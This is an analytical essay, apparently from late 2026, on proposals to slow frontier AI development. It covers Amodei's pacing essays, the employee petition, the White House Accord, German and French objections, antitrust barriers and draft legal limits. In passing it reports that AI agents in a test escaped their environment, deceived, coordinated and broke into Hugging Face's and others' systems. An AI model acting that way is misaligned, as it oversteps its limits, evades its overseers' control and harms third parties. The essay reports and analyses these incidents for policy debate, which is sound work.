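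If the Commission opens its investigations, how it treats the unreleased models will matter most for the pace of AI. It could build its case on GPT-5.6 Sol alone, which would be legally safer, and fine OpenAI without deciding whether the Act covers a model that stays inside the company.

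## Anthropic's September 2026 proposal to slow down, and Washington's response

The incidents of summer 2026 helped change what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted from governments. In June he asked them to test AI models before release. In September he argued that companies must also improve their models more slowly.

### From testing models to pacing them

In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei used the US Federal Aviation Administration as an example for AI regulation. An outside body would test every AI model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. If the risks were unacceptable, the government could block or reverse the model's release. Amodei thought tougher rules might become necessary "perhaps relatively soon", but he didn't want to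 write them in advance.

Under this plan, a company could still train its next model as fast as it liked. Alex Amadori of the campaign group ControlAI objected that governments need to restrict the development of powerful AI, not just its deployment. The criticism is fair if the main danger is recursive self-improvement, which doesn't depend on a model being released.

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces the full text. The signatories warned that AI progress might speed up "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Their one request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, and they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

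On the first day, 1,134 people signed, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A week later the congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026), in *STATEMENT*, put the number at more than 1,300 and also called for mandatory rules. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed. On the first evening, the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, according to figures thezvi quotes. The staff numbers come from LinkedIn and presumably include salespeople and lawyers, so the share among researchers was probably higher.

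The signatories didn't slow down on their own because a company that did so would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In a 4 September document from the New York State Assembly (2026), some politicians asked the companies to at least start negotiating a pacing agreement immediately, with terms that outsiders could verify, because AI was likely to move faster than governments.

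### Why Amodei changed his mind

Eight days later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", and gave two reasons.

One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building AI. There is some public evidence for this, though it supports the acceleration better than the cause. Anthropic reported in June that its Claude models were writing the large majority of the code it added to its own software. METR's later analysis of OpenAI's pretraining loss also shows a sharp acceleration, though it starts in February. But writing code is only part of AI research, and OpenAI may have been catching up after two poor years.

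Amodei's other reason was the attack on Hugging Face, which did little economic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents just as willing to misbehave but much more capable could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

This assumes that companies won't fix the problem in the meantime. OpenAI failed to contain its agents and then failed to notice the attack for days, and it could correct both failures without slowing its research. Amodei replies that this was not one company's mistake and that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it. The record supports his first point, since by the end of September Anthropic had reported four cases of its own and Meta had disclosed one, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'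 Safety Accord*. Still, widespread security failures are first a reason to improve security. They become a reason to slow down if capabilities are growing faster than companies can fix their defences, as Amodei believes.

### One commitment and two requests

By pacing, Amodei means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it. Training would continue. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

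| Step | What would happen | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside assessors get continuing, employee-like access to each frontier company | Anthropic committed itself and asked governments to require the same of its rivals |
| Coordination among democracies | Frontier companies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress | A request, which depends on rivals and on government support |
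| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones | A request, which depends on governments, including China's |

The only step that Anthropic could take alone, and the only one it committed to, does not slow anything. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) adds that they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They could see models that never leave the company, which the EU AI Act may not cover. But they would have no power to stop a training run. (Anthropic's first delays came in November, when it announced a 14-day wait before new models help to improve their successors and postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*.)

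Embedded evaluators would matter more once companies had agreed on a limit, because each company could then trust that the others were keeping to it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma in its headline. In that case, trust would not be enough, and the evaluators would need to be backed by penalties. If Carlsmith is right that the race is closer to a stag hunt, reliable information might be enough.

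For the global step, Amodei thought the most feasible agreement was a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Getting rival governments to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing on a speed limit for recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compared this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. The comparison is a little generous, because satellites can't photograph a better training algorithm the way they could photograph missile silos.

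### Why competition law stands in the way

Competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to compete less. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The EU's treaty specifically prohibits agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

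Unlike the carmakers, whose deal made their products dirtier, AI companies would slow down to make theirs safer, but good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978 an association of American engineers told the Supreme Court that competition on price would lead to unsafe buildings, so its members should not bid against each other. The court replied that a company can't justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful, which only legislators can decide.

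People disagree about how much of a problem antitrust law is for AI companies. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company didn't need to wait for an exemption before working on safety. The competition lawyer Evan Miller likewise thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, as he writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse".

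Separating safety work from limits on speed resolves much of this disagreement. Under existing law, rivals can probably share test methods or warn each other about security flaws. An agreement not to train a more capable model before a certain date is much riskier, because it looks like a classic cartel. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether an agreement to slow new capabilities for safety reasons needs special protection.

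So an exemption matters most for the part of Amodei's plan that would actually slow AI. Critics also have most reason to distrust that part, since a few dominant companies could use a broad exemption to keep prices high or shut out newcomers. A law that directly limited the pace of AI development would avoid both problems, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal with each other.

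### What would companies do with the time?

Amodei rejected a pause in 2023 and still thinks he was right. In his September essay, he writes that the question was always what you would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight and believes that an extra year or two of alignment research before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

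There are good arguments for this. Nobody in 2023 could have collected records like those METR studied after the Hugging Face attack. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had even less to study, and much of their work was theoretical. Researchers also have better tools now. One commenter quoted by thezvi used to think that slowing down was pointless, and still thinks a one-year pause at GPT-2 would have changed nothing. But he now thinks another six months might determine the outcome, because he has seen how much AI agents speed up the best alignment researchers he knows.

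A year of alignment research is therefore probably worth more today than it was in 2023, but a pause would have been useful then too. The signatories of the 2023 letter also wanted independent audits, new regulators and rules on liability, which take years to set up and can be studied without an advanced model. If a six-month pause had delayed all later AI by six months while European law kept to its timetable, the attack on Hugging Face would have happened in January 2027, after the Commission gained the power to impose fines, instead of three weeks before. In reality, the companies would probably have made up some of the lost time.

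Amodei's essays support this objection. In June he complained that governments' early actions were at least a year out of step with AI. In September he listed more time for public debate as one benefit of slowing down. Both would also have been reasons to slow down in 2023. His best reply is that nobody knew then what form the risks would take, so legislators might have written useless rules. That is a good argument against detailed safety requirements, but a weak one against hiring experts or giving a regulator the power to ask questions.

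Someone could also repeat Amodei's argument forever. By 2029, today's models may seem too primitive to have taught us much, and a company could then say that slowing down in 2026 would have been pointless because the informative models had not arrived yet. His argument holds only if today's models resemble the dangerous future ones closely enough for the lessons to carry over. The Hugging Face attack gives some reason to think they do, since the agents deceived, coordinated and broke into other people's systems. But a Google DeepMind researcher who signed the July petition pointed out that we can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters. More experiments on current models may not solve that problem.

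It's also unclear how much a delay of a year or two would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the risk is 20% today. If research halves it each year, it falls to 5% after two years, which is a great reduction. If research removes only a tenth of it each year, it falls to about 16%. Nobody has measured the true rate, so Amodei can only hope that the risk would fall "greatly". But his case for slowing down doesn't depend on that, because even at the slower rate the first year removes two percentage points of risk, well above the 0.75 points that Carlsmith thinks would justify a year's delay.

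This assumes that companies would spend the time on safety. They could move people and chips from capabilities to alignment today without any agreement, and thezvi thinks that all of them are massively underinvesting in alignment. A company that has to wait a year might use it to build products instead, so a rule that ties the next step to a safety result, as Pachocki proposed, looks better than one that only makes everyone wait.

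### Who should set the pace?

Amodei's rivals were surprisingly supportive. ABC News reports that Altman and Elon Musk both said in the days around the essay that AI development needs to slow down. Those statements did not commit either man to a slower pace. Altman also called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would have them too.

Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei means what he writes but doesn't think AI companies should regulate themselves. He points out that Anthropic was leading the race and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay its stock market listing. OpenAI did postpone its listing. In Karpf's view, each of the three steps benefits Anthropic, and the company can revise them whenever they become inconvenient.

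Karpf is most convincing on the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks accept those supervisors because the government requires them to and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn that much, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. If they earn a fifth of that, they will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. He expects something like the relationship between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to expose its fraud.

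METR's researchers published findings from their work at OpenAI that embarrassed the company, which is some evidence that auditors can stay independent. But they depended on OpenAI for access, which could compromise that independence.

Karpf is less fair when he writes that Amodei wants us to trust the industry to regulate itself. In June, Amodei asked for government power to block releases, and in September he asked governments to require embedded evaluators. Giving evaluators public funding and legal protection from dismissal would address most of Karpf's complaints about the first step.

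The suspicion that Anthropic is acting out of self-interest is harder to dispel. A slowdown that applies equally to everyone tends to keep the leader ahead, and Amodei presents pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the rules, but it isn't evidence that a slowdown would be a mistake, because a proposal can be good for both the public and Anthropic.

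Amodei's essays also explain why Anthropic builds AI despite being so worried about it. He argues that if careful companies stay out, the world either loses the benefits of AI or leaves them to authoritarian powers. Anthropic therefore tries to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, which matters a great deal when many of them can build it. Critics could still ask why a careful company has to be first.

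### The White House Accord

The US government had already held back individual models. In the two months before the July petition, Nolan reports, it forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But President Trump opposed a general slowdown and responded to the summer's incidents with a voluntary agreement.

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. The name is misleading, because "super intelligence" is simply Trump's preferred term for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. Mascellino describes the four layers of oversight that companies should set up:

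1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the people responsible for the first three layers and receives their reports.

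The accord's one advantage over the EU AI Act is that it covers training as well as deployment, so it applies to the kind of internal test that went wrong in July. But it creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Meta, which had refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, signed the accord, perhaps because no regulator can enforce it.

A public promise can still have some legal weight. The Federal Trade Commission has taken companies to court for breaking their own privacy promises and could try the same with safety promises, but the accord's loose wording would make that difficult. The accord also requires little that is new. According to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), the six companies had already adopted several of the practices, and OpenAI's controls had not stopped its agents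 from reaching the internet.

Even people who welcomed the accord reacted differently. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" for safety.

None of the four layers limits how fast companies can develop models. Companies must monitor capabilities, but the accord sets no level at which they have to stop and no minimum time between models. A board committee that insisted on fixing a serious problem could delay a model, as it could before the accord. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Those meetings would be a natural place to negotiate the limits Amodei wants. But the accord doesn't exempt the companies from competition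 law, so discussing how to test a model there would carry much less legal risk than discussing when to train the next one.

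## Why Germany and France rejected a slowdown

Germany's digital ministry rejected a slowdown for Europe two days after Amodei published his September essay, and France's finance minister did the same two days later. Neither government denied that advanced AI is dangerous. The Germans objected that Europe would become more dependent on foreign technology, and the French added that the American companies wanted a slowdown because they were ahead.

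### What Berlin said

On 14 September 2026 a German ministry spokesperson said that stopping AI development was not a viable option for Europe, because digital sovereignty required more development and innovation. *Almanya yapay zeka denetimine ABD ve Çin'in katılmasını istedi*, from the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, gives the fullest account. The ministry said it took the developers' warnings seriously. It described models that break out of test environments and get into other systems by themselves as a "completely new threat scenario" that would require new policy. It also said effective international control would have to include the United States and China, and that Berlin would raise the matter in the G7. According to ifeng's *德国数字部* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, the government was already raising it there.

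Amodei had asked companies to slow down, not to stop. *Bundesregierung gegen Drosselung der KI-Entwicklung in Europa* (2026), a German news report, describes the government as sceptical of "throttling" AI research, so Berlin probably meant to reject a slowdown as well as a pause. But its reason is a much stronger argument against a pause. Europe would clearly become more dependent if it stopped developing AI, while the effect on Europe would be far less obvious if the frontier companies, almost none of them European, took longer over each new model.

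The ministry didn't say what the new policy should be. One option is to impose safety duties during a model's development, since OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. But the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, had objected in May to regulating the development phase, and after the July attack he called for Europe to become self-sufficient faster. Self-sufficiency would not have prevented that attack, because the agents escaped from OpenAI's own test environment.

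The G7 is also an awkward place to negotiate with China, which isn't a member. Anadolu Ajansı reported that China sees the proposal to slow AI as a "Cold War tactic". The G7 could still help the United States and its allies agree among themselves first, which is roughly the second of Amodei's three steps.

Chancellor Merz has since repeated the case for speed. *Chancellor Friedrich Merz says Germany and Europe must build their own AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 2 November he told a conference in Berlin that digital sovereignty was "a truly existential question". He wants Germany to be able to develop and run its own technology across the whole supply chain, from hardware to software, and admitted that this would take an enormous effort. At a digital summit that month he again asked for speed, but also for AI that stays bound to human values. These demands are compatible only if developers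 learn to control AI as fast as they make it more capable, and Amodei argues for a slowdown on the grounds that control is lagging behind.

Wildberger seems optimistic about the race. In dpa-AFX's *Wildberger hält europäische KI-Aufholjagd für möglich* (2026), from late November, he says Germany and Europe are not fighting a lost cause. France hasn't softened its position either. President Emmanuel Macron called for more public and private AI investment on 3 December, according to Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026), though he also warned companies against replacing junior employees with language models.

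### The June cut-off

The sovereignty argument against a slowdown is that Europe relies on American models, which their developers or the US government could withdraw at any time. Europe's only protection is to have good models of its own, and since it is already behind, slowing down would mean waiting longer for them.

This argument was tested in June 2026, when the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its two most powerful models. Leading figures in France's presidential race warned of an "AI war" and called for independence, according to Boursorama's *"Guerre de l'IA", "souveraineté"* (2026). The cut-off lasted two weeks according to the Taiwanese report *法國財長示警* (Sun Media, 2026), but several weeks according to Nolan's article on the July petition. Fortune (2026) found that the risk of dependence now felt much more real to European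 companies and policymakers.

So the danger is real, even between allies. A company can't remove it by choosing a more trustworthy supplier, because the order came from Washington, not Anthropic. France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, answered "unpredictability" when a journalist asked him about the risk of further restrictions under President Trump.

It is less clear that Europe needs frontier models to protect itself. The order covered Anthropic's two strongest models and left the weaker ones available. A company that uses AI to translate manuals or answer customers could have switched to one of those with little loss. A model it had already downloaded and ran on its own computers would have been safer still, because nobody abroad could switch it off. For most of the economy, an independent model a year or two behind the best would be enough protection.

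Cyber defence is the main exception. Defenders with the second-strongest model may lose to attackers with the strongest. American companies already decide who gets their most capable security models. OpenAI's head of core platforms, Thibault Sottiaux, told Fortune that the company restricts them to members of a "trusted access program". A European hospital or power company that isn't on the list has to wait, whether or not Washington intervenes. Europe therefore has a good reason to want its own frontier model or guaranteed access to one.

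The June order also left Anthropic free to continue training. That is the worst combination for Europe, because Europeans lose access while the leader keeps advancing. If a limit on training instead stopped all companies from building the next model for now, Americans would have to do without it too, and Europeans would lose nothing relative to them. The sovereignty argument is therefore strong against rules that delay or restrict release, but much weaker against rules that limit what companies develop.

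Germany's own plans may not make it independent soon. If the planned quadrupling of its AI computing power takes four years, capacity will grow by about 41% a year, and Germany will fall further behind if American capacity grows faster. Stanciuc reports that companies including Amazon and Nvidia joined investment pledges worth more than €225 billion at a summit in October. Because Amazon also answers to the US government, its share of the money will add more to Germany's computing capacity than to its independence.

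Merz said that Germany must avoid becoming "entirely dependent" on others. That is a much more modest goal than owning the whole supply chain. Europe could achieve it with a few solid models of its own, enough computers to run them and public services that can switch between suppliers. It could do this without winning a race at the frontier, even if progress there were slow.

### Would a limit on the leaders hurt Europe?

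The effect of a slowdown depends heavily on who slows down, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose European developers are 12 months behind the leaders and both advance at the same speed. The numbers are invented, and the table gives progress in months at today's pace.

| What happens over two years | Leaders advance by | Europe advances by | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps today's pace | 24 | 24 | 12 |
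| Only Europe halves its pace | 24 | 12 | 24 |
| Everyone halves their pace | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Only the leaders halve their pace | 12 | 24 | 0 |
| Nobody slows down, and the leaders double their pace | 48 | 24 | 36 |

The sovereignty argument holds if Europe alone slows down, but Amodei didn't propose that. If everyone slows down equally, the capability gap stays the same, though Europe needs 24 months instead of 12 to reach the leaders' current level. If only the leaders slow down, Europe catches up.

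The last row matters most if Amodei is right that AI now speeds up its own development. The leading companies have the best models for AI research, and some of those models are never released. Without a slowdown, Europe would then fall further behind every year, even if its developers kept working at today's pace. A government that believed this and wanted to catch up should be among the strongest supporters of limiting the leading companies.

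The table probably overstates Europe's gain, because followers learn from leaders by reading their papers, copying their products and using their models to write code. If slower leaders cut Europe's own pace by a quarter, Europe would advance by 18 months in two years and still be six months behind. This smaller gain would still close half of the original gap.

A slowdown would also mean that German engineering firms, which buy American models, would get better ones later. The delay might hurt them less than the government fears. Stanciuc reports that the Ifo economics institute judges Germany not yet ready to benefit fully from AI, because of its small high-tech sector, weak digital public services, skills shortage and reliance on paper. A country that hasn't made full use of this year's models loses relatively little if next year's are late. The leading AI companies might also move researchers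 left idle by the slowdown to products, which would make it harder for European companies to compete with them for customers.

Whether a slowdown helps European companies catch up also depends on the kind of limit the leaders accept. Suppose the leader scores 100 on a measure of capability and a European company scores 70. Under a common ceiling of 110, the leader soon has to stop, while the European company can keep improving until it catches up. Under a rule that lets every company improve by 10 points a year, the gap stays at 30 for as long as the rule lasts.

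Lescure's complaint fits the second kind of limit. He told Reuters that the American proposal amounted to "making everyone behind them slow down so they can stay in first place" (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026, *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown*). The complaint mostly doesn't apply to the common limits that OpenAI's chief scientist later proposed. A common ceiling would still stop a European company from overtaking the leader, but European companies are a long way from doing so.

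Ben Brooks, head of public policy at the German start-up Black Forest Labs, told Loeve and colleagues that "arbitrary thresholds" separating big labs from new entrants would discourage open innovation at or near the frontier. This is a reasonable concern for a company just below a threshold. It may decide not to grow if crossing it brings heavy duties, and investors may value the company less because they expect this. The concern is also a reason to set the threshold high and increase the duties gradually, which would leave nearly every European developer unaffected.

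Daniel Abbou, who heads Germany's AI industry association, told the same journalists that the whole debate was "irrelevant" for European firms because they had to catch up first. If he is right, Germany could support a limit on frontier models without harming those firms. Brooks, however, thinks that thresholds would do real damage. They can't both be right about the same rule, so a government that listens to both should ask which rule each has in mind.

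### Does it matter who benefits?

Mistral accused the leading AI companies of self-interest before anyone at Anthropic proposed a slowdown. In June, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, spoke of "marketing of fear" and said that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted regulation only to stop competitors from catching up, according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026). On 15 September, Boursorama's *Appels à réguler l'IA* (2026) reports, the company accused some developers of using the moment to strengthen their market position and pointed out that the risks had been clear for months. Mistral's question about timing is fair, but in raising it the company also conceded that there are risks.

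In *Was steckt hinter dem Ruf nach einer Verlangsamung der KI-Entwicklung?*, Germany's Weizenbaum-Institut asked one of its researchers, Sebastian Koth, why a company would call for rules that restrict it. Economists' standard explanation is that a rule can pay for itself if it costs rivals more. A company that spends €300 million a year on complying with a rule comes out ahead if the rule keeps away a competitor who would have taken €1 billion of its sales.

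That explanation fits some rules well, such as an expensive licence for every new model, but it fits a slowdown at the frontier less well. Such a slowdown would hold back the rivals close behind Anthropic, mainly OpenAI and Google, rather than a much smaller company in Paris. Even so, Altman and Musk agreed that AI should slow down, but this is only weak evidence against the charge because they didn't commit to anything.

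Even if the charge is true, whether it should change anyone's mind depends on whether outsiders can check what the company claims. If a company says that its agents broke into another company's systems, and independent investigators confirm this from the records, the company's motives don't matter. But they matter a great deal when it says that AI inside its own laboratories is advancing drastically faster and nobody outside can check.

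Some invented probabilities show how much a profit motive weakens a company's warning. Suppose you think there's a 30% chance that the danger is serious enough to justify a slowdown. A company with nothing to gain would ask for one with a probability of 90% if the danger were serious and 10% if it weren't, so its request should raise your estimate to 79%. A company that would profit from a slowdown might be just as likely to ask if the danger were serious, but 60% likely to ask if it weren't. Its request should raise your estimate only to 39%. That is still an increase, yet some of the replies from Europe seem to treat such a warning as evidence that everything is fine.

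The critics have something to gain too, as does almost everyone in this debate, so an interest alone is no reason to exclude anyone. The French state holds an indirect stake in Mistral, Sun Media reports, so Lescure was defending a company his government has money in. Raphael Auphan, chief operating officer of the Swiss company Proton, called the American proposals "totally self-serving", but Proton sells privacy software as an alternative to American services. Kristian Kersting, the Darmstadt professor who criticised the plan, had invested in Aleph Alpha.

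Kersting's criticism deserves an answer regardless of what he owns. He told Loeve and colleagues that Amodei's plan amounted to "regulatory capture", because a handful of large companies would decide what counts as dangerous, pick the inspectors and get an exemption from competition law. These are serious flaws in an agreement between companies, but they don't show that AI shouldn't slow down. They resemble Karpf's complaints and have much the same remedy, which is for a government to set the limit and pay the evaluators.

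Germany and France now object to companies writing their own rules, but in 2023 they proposed this for foundation models. Both positions suited European developers. Helping those developers is an understandable aim for a government, but it isn't evidence of how dangerous frontier AI is.

### Control through speed

Lescure also urged France and Europe, on 16 September, to speed up so that they could control the risks of AI, according to the Cypriot news agency ΚΥΠΕ's report *Η επιβράδυνση της ΤΝ εξυπηρετεί συμφέροντα μεγάλων αμερικανικών εταιρειών* (2026).

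This argument has some merit. People who have built large models are better at inspecting them, and Europe is short of such people. A government with a frontier company at home can also negotiate by promising to restrain that company if others restrain theirs. But faster development in Europe would not give anyone in Paris control over a test in San Francisco. If Europe reached the frontier, it would add another competitor to a close race, and in the 2013 model of competing teams, more teams lead to less care. Lescure's plan would make Europe safer only if the extra expertise and bargaining power outweighed the risk from extra competition.

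He is more realistic than most about how far Europe has to go. Ten days before Amodei's essay, he warned that a European strategy built only on Mistral would be doomed because it depended on a single company. The European Commission had already begun to look beyond Mistral. In June, Sun Media reports, it commissioned an Italian-German consortium to develop a leading European model on the EU's public supercomputers.

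### Europeans who want more restraint

Unlike Germany, the Commission has not rejected a slowdown. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said on 16 September that the EU's AI rules put it in a position to shape global efforts to tackle the risks. Her statement did not endorse a slowdown either. It was also optimistic, because it is unclear whether those rules cover tests of unreleased models.

Clément Delangue, chief executive of the French-American company Hugging Face, wrote that it was time to accelerate, but he supported Amodei's proposal to put independent evaluators inside AI companies. His opposition to a slowdown carries some weight because OpenAI's agents attacked his company in July, giving him more reason than most to want one. His support for evaluators suggests that he blames poor oversight more than speed.

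Others in Europe, such as the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, are more worried about the speed of AI development itself. In Britain, King Charles hosted technology leaders on 17 September to discuss the risks. In the same month that the German government rejected a slowdown, epd reported that a large majority of Germans supported one. Voters may not have considered what a slowdown would mean for German industry, but the government can't easily claim that it was only doing what the public wanted.

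The ministry's statement leaves room for a different policy. The ministry rejects stopping development in Europe and asks for international control that includes the United States and China, but it doesn't argue that American companies should go as fast as they like. In the G7, Germany could support a common ceiling on frontier models and ask in return for a guarantee that the United States will not cut off its allies from the models below it. European developers would get time to catch up, and European companies would have less reason to fear a repeat of what happened in June. This proposal would serve both of Berlin's stated aims, though Washington might well refuse it, since President Trump opposes a general slowdown.

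## How a legal limit on the pace of AI could be written and checked

Someone has to write a common ceiling on frontier models before Germany or anyone else can support it. The text has to specify what it limits, who decides, what triggers the limit, how the limit ends and what happens to violators.

Several proposals for a legal limit exist, but none is law. Amodei's November essay outlines principles for a US statute. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, lists four options for US regulation. The same research group's scenario *AI 2040* describes Plan A, a deal between the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence.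 Four nonprofits have also asked a California court to stop frontier AI development.

| Draft | What it limits | Who decides | Trigger | How it ends | What happens to a violator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's principles | Risky training, internal use and releases, and the rate of progress | US government | Unacceptable risk, or a much more capable model | The waiting period expires, the other rules stay | The government blocks the model |
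| AI Futures Project's US options | Compute for research, the age of models that do research, or risk | US government, with auditors inside companies | A government decision, at the latest when AI can replace human programmers | The government adjusts the limits as evidence comes in | Penalties, not yet specified |
| Plan A | All training at first, later secret research | The United States and China | Their agreement | Training resumes once research is open to both sides | If the deal collapses, new data centres are lost |
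| MIRI treaty | Training compute and research towards superintelligence | A council led by the United States and China | 10^24 FLOP | Researchers have a long record of solving alignment problems | Sanctions, and if necessary action to disrupt the project |
| Nonprofits' lawsuit | Development of the most advanced models | A court in San Francisco | A ruling that the companies' conduct is unlawful | The court lifts or changes its order | Contempt of court |

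### Amodei's five principles

Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes what each principle would require:

1. Companies assess a frontier model's risks whenever they start training it or start using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or evaluators they license, test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks. The government can block a release, and also training or internal use.
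3. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit prevents "full" recursive self-improvement, with no human involvement. For example, a company might have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The second principle goes well beyond Amodei's request in June, which was only for power over releases. He also wants a well-defined procedure for blocking models, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic has good reason to ask for this, since the US government suspended two of its models in June.

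The last two principles would slow AI most directly, but they are the vaguest. Stanton does not report how long the waiting period would be or how fast AI would be allowed to progress, and a law would have to specify both.

Anthropic's 14-day wait is experimental and applies to each model that "advances the frontier" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Its direct effect is small. If a company finishes such a model every four months, a two-week wait removes about an eighth of the time in which its newest model can speed up research, and the company can still use the previous model during the wait. The main value of the wait is that Anthropic will have to define which tasks count as improving the next model, and any law of this kind would need such a definition.

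Anthropic's decision to postpone its next pretraining run from November to January sets it back more. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He says the company wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, and that no incident caused the delay. Anthropic can still improve its methods while it waits, though, and its rivals can keep training.

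Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if it ever lost that belief. The argument about authoritarian states is strong against a pause by one country but doesn't apply to a pause that China joins and others can verify. The benefits also count against the slowdown he proposes, though less heavily. So his case against a joint pause depends mostly on his confidence that companies can make AI safe while they keep developing it, and few outsiders have the information he bases that on.

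A federal law like this could still be years away. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to work on AI, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any regulation. Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in both houses. Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, so California or New York could act first.

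### Limiting chips, AI researchers or risk

The AI Futures Project has done more than Amodei to quantify pacing. Its simplest option is a temporary pause, during which a company would have to use all its computing power to run existing models for customers, leaving none for training. The government could impose this quickly, but the group sees it as a stopgap.

The next option is to set minimum shares of compute for certain uses. For example, a company might have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. A company that now uses half of its compute for that last purpose would have to cut that share to a tenth of its present level or less.

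Companies would be tempted to label ordinary research as safety research, and a regulator would struggle to tell them apart. The group therefore proposes making companies publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used the share for capabilities would be paying for work it had to share with every competitor. This would avoid arguments about what counts as safety research. But researchers often need to study a company's secret methods to make its models safe, and the company won't want to publish those. The group suggests starting with a share of about 5%, allowing some exceptions, and raising the share if the arrangement works.

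A different rule would let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The faster AI improves, the larger the rule's effect would be. If capabilities, by some measure, double every three months, a nine-month-old model would be an eighth as capable as the newest one. If they double every three years, it would be 84% as capable. People who doubt that recursive self-improvement will happen quickly should therefore expect the rule to have little effect, and may be willing to accept it.

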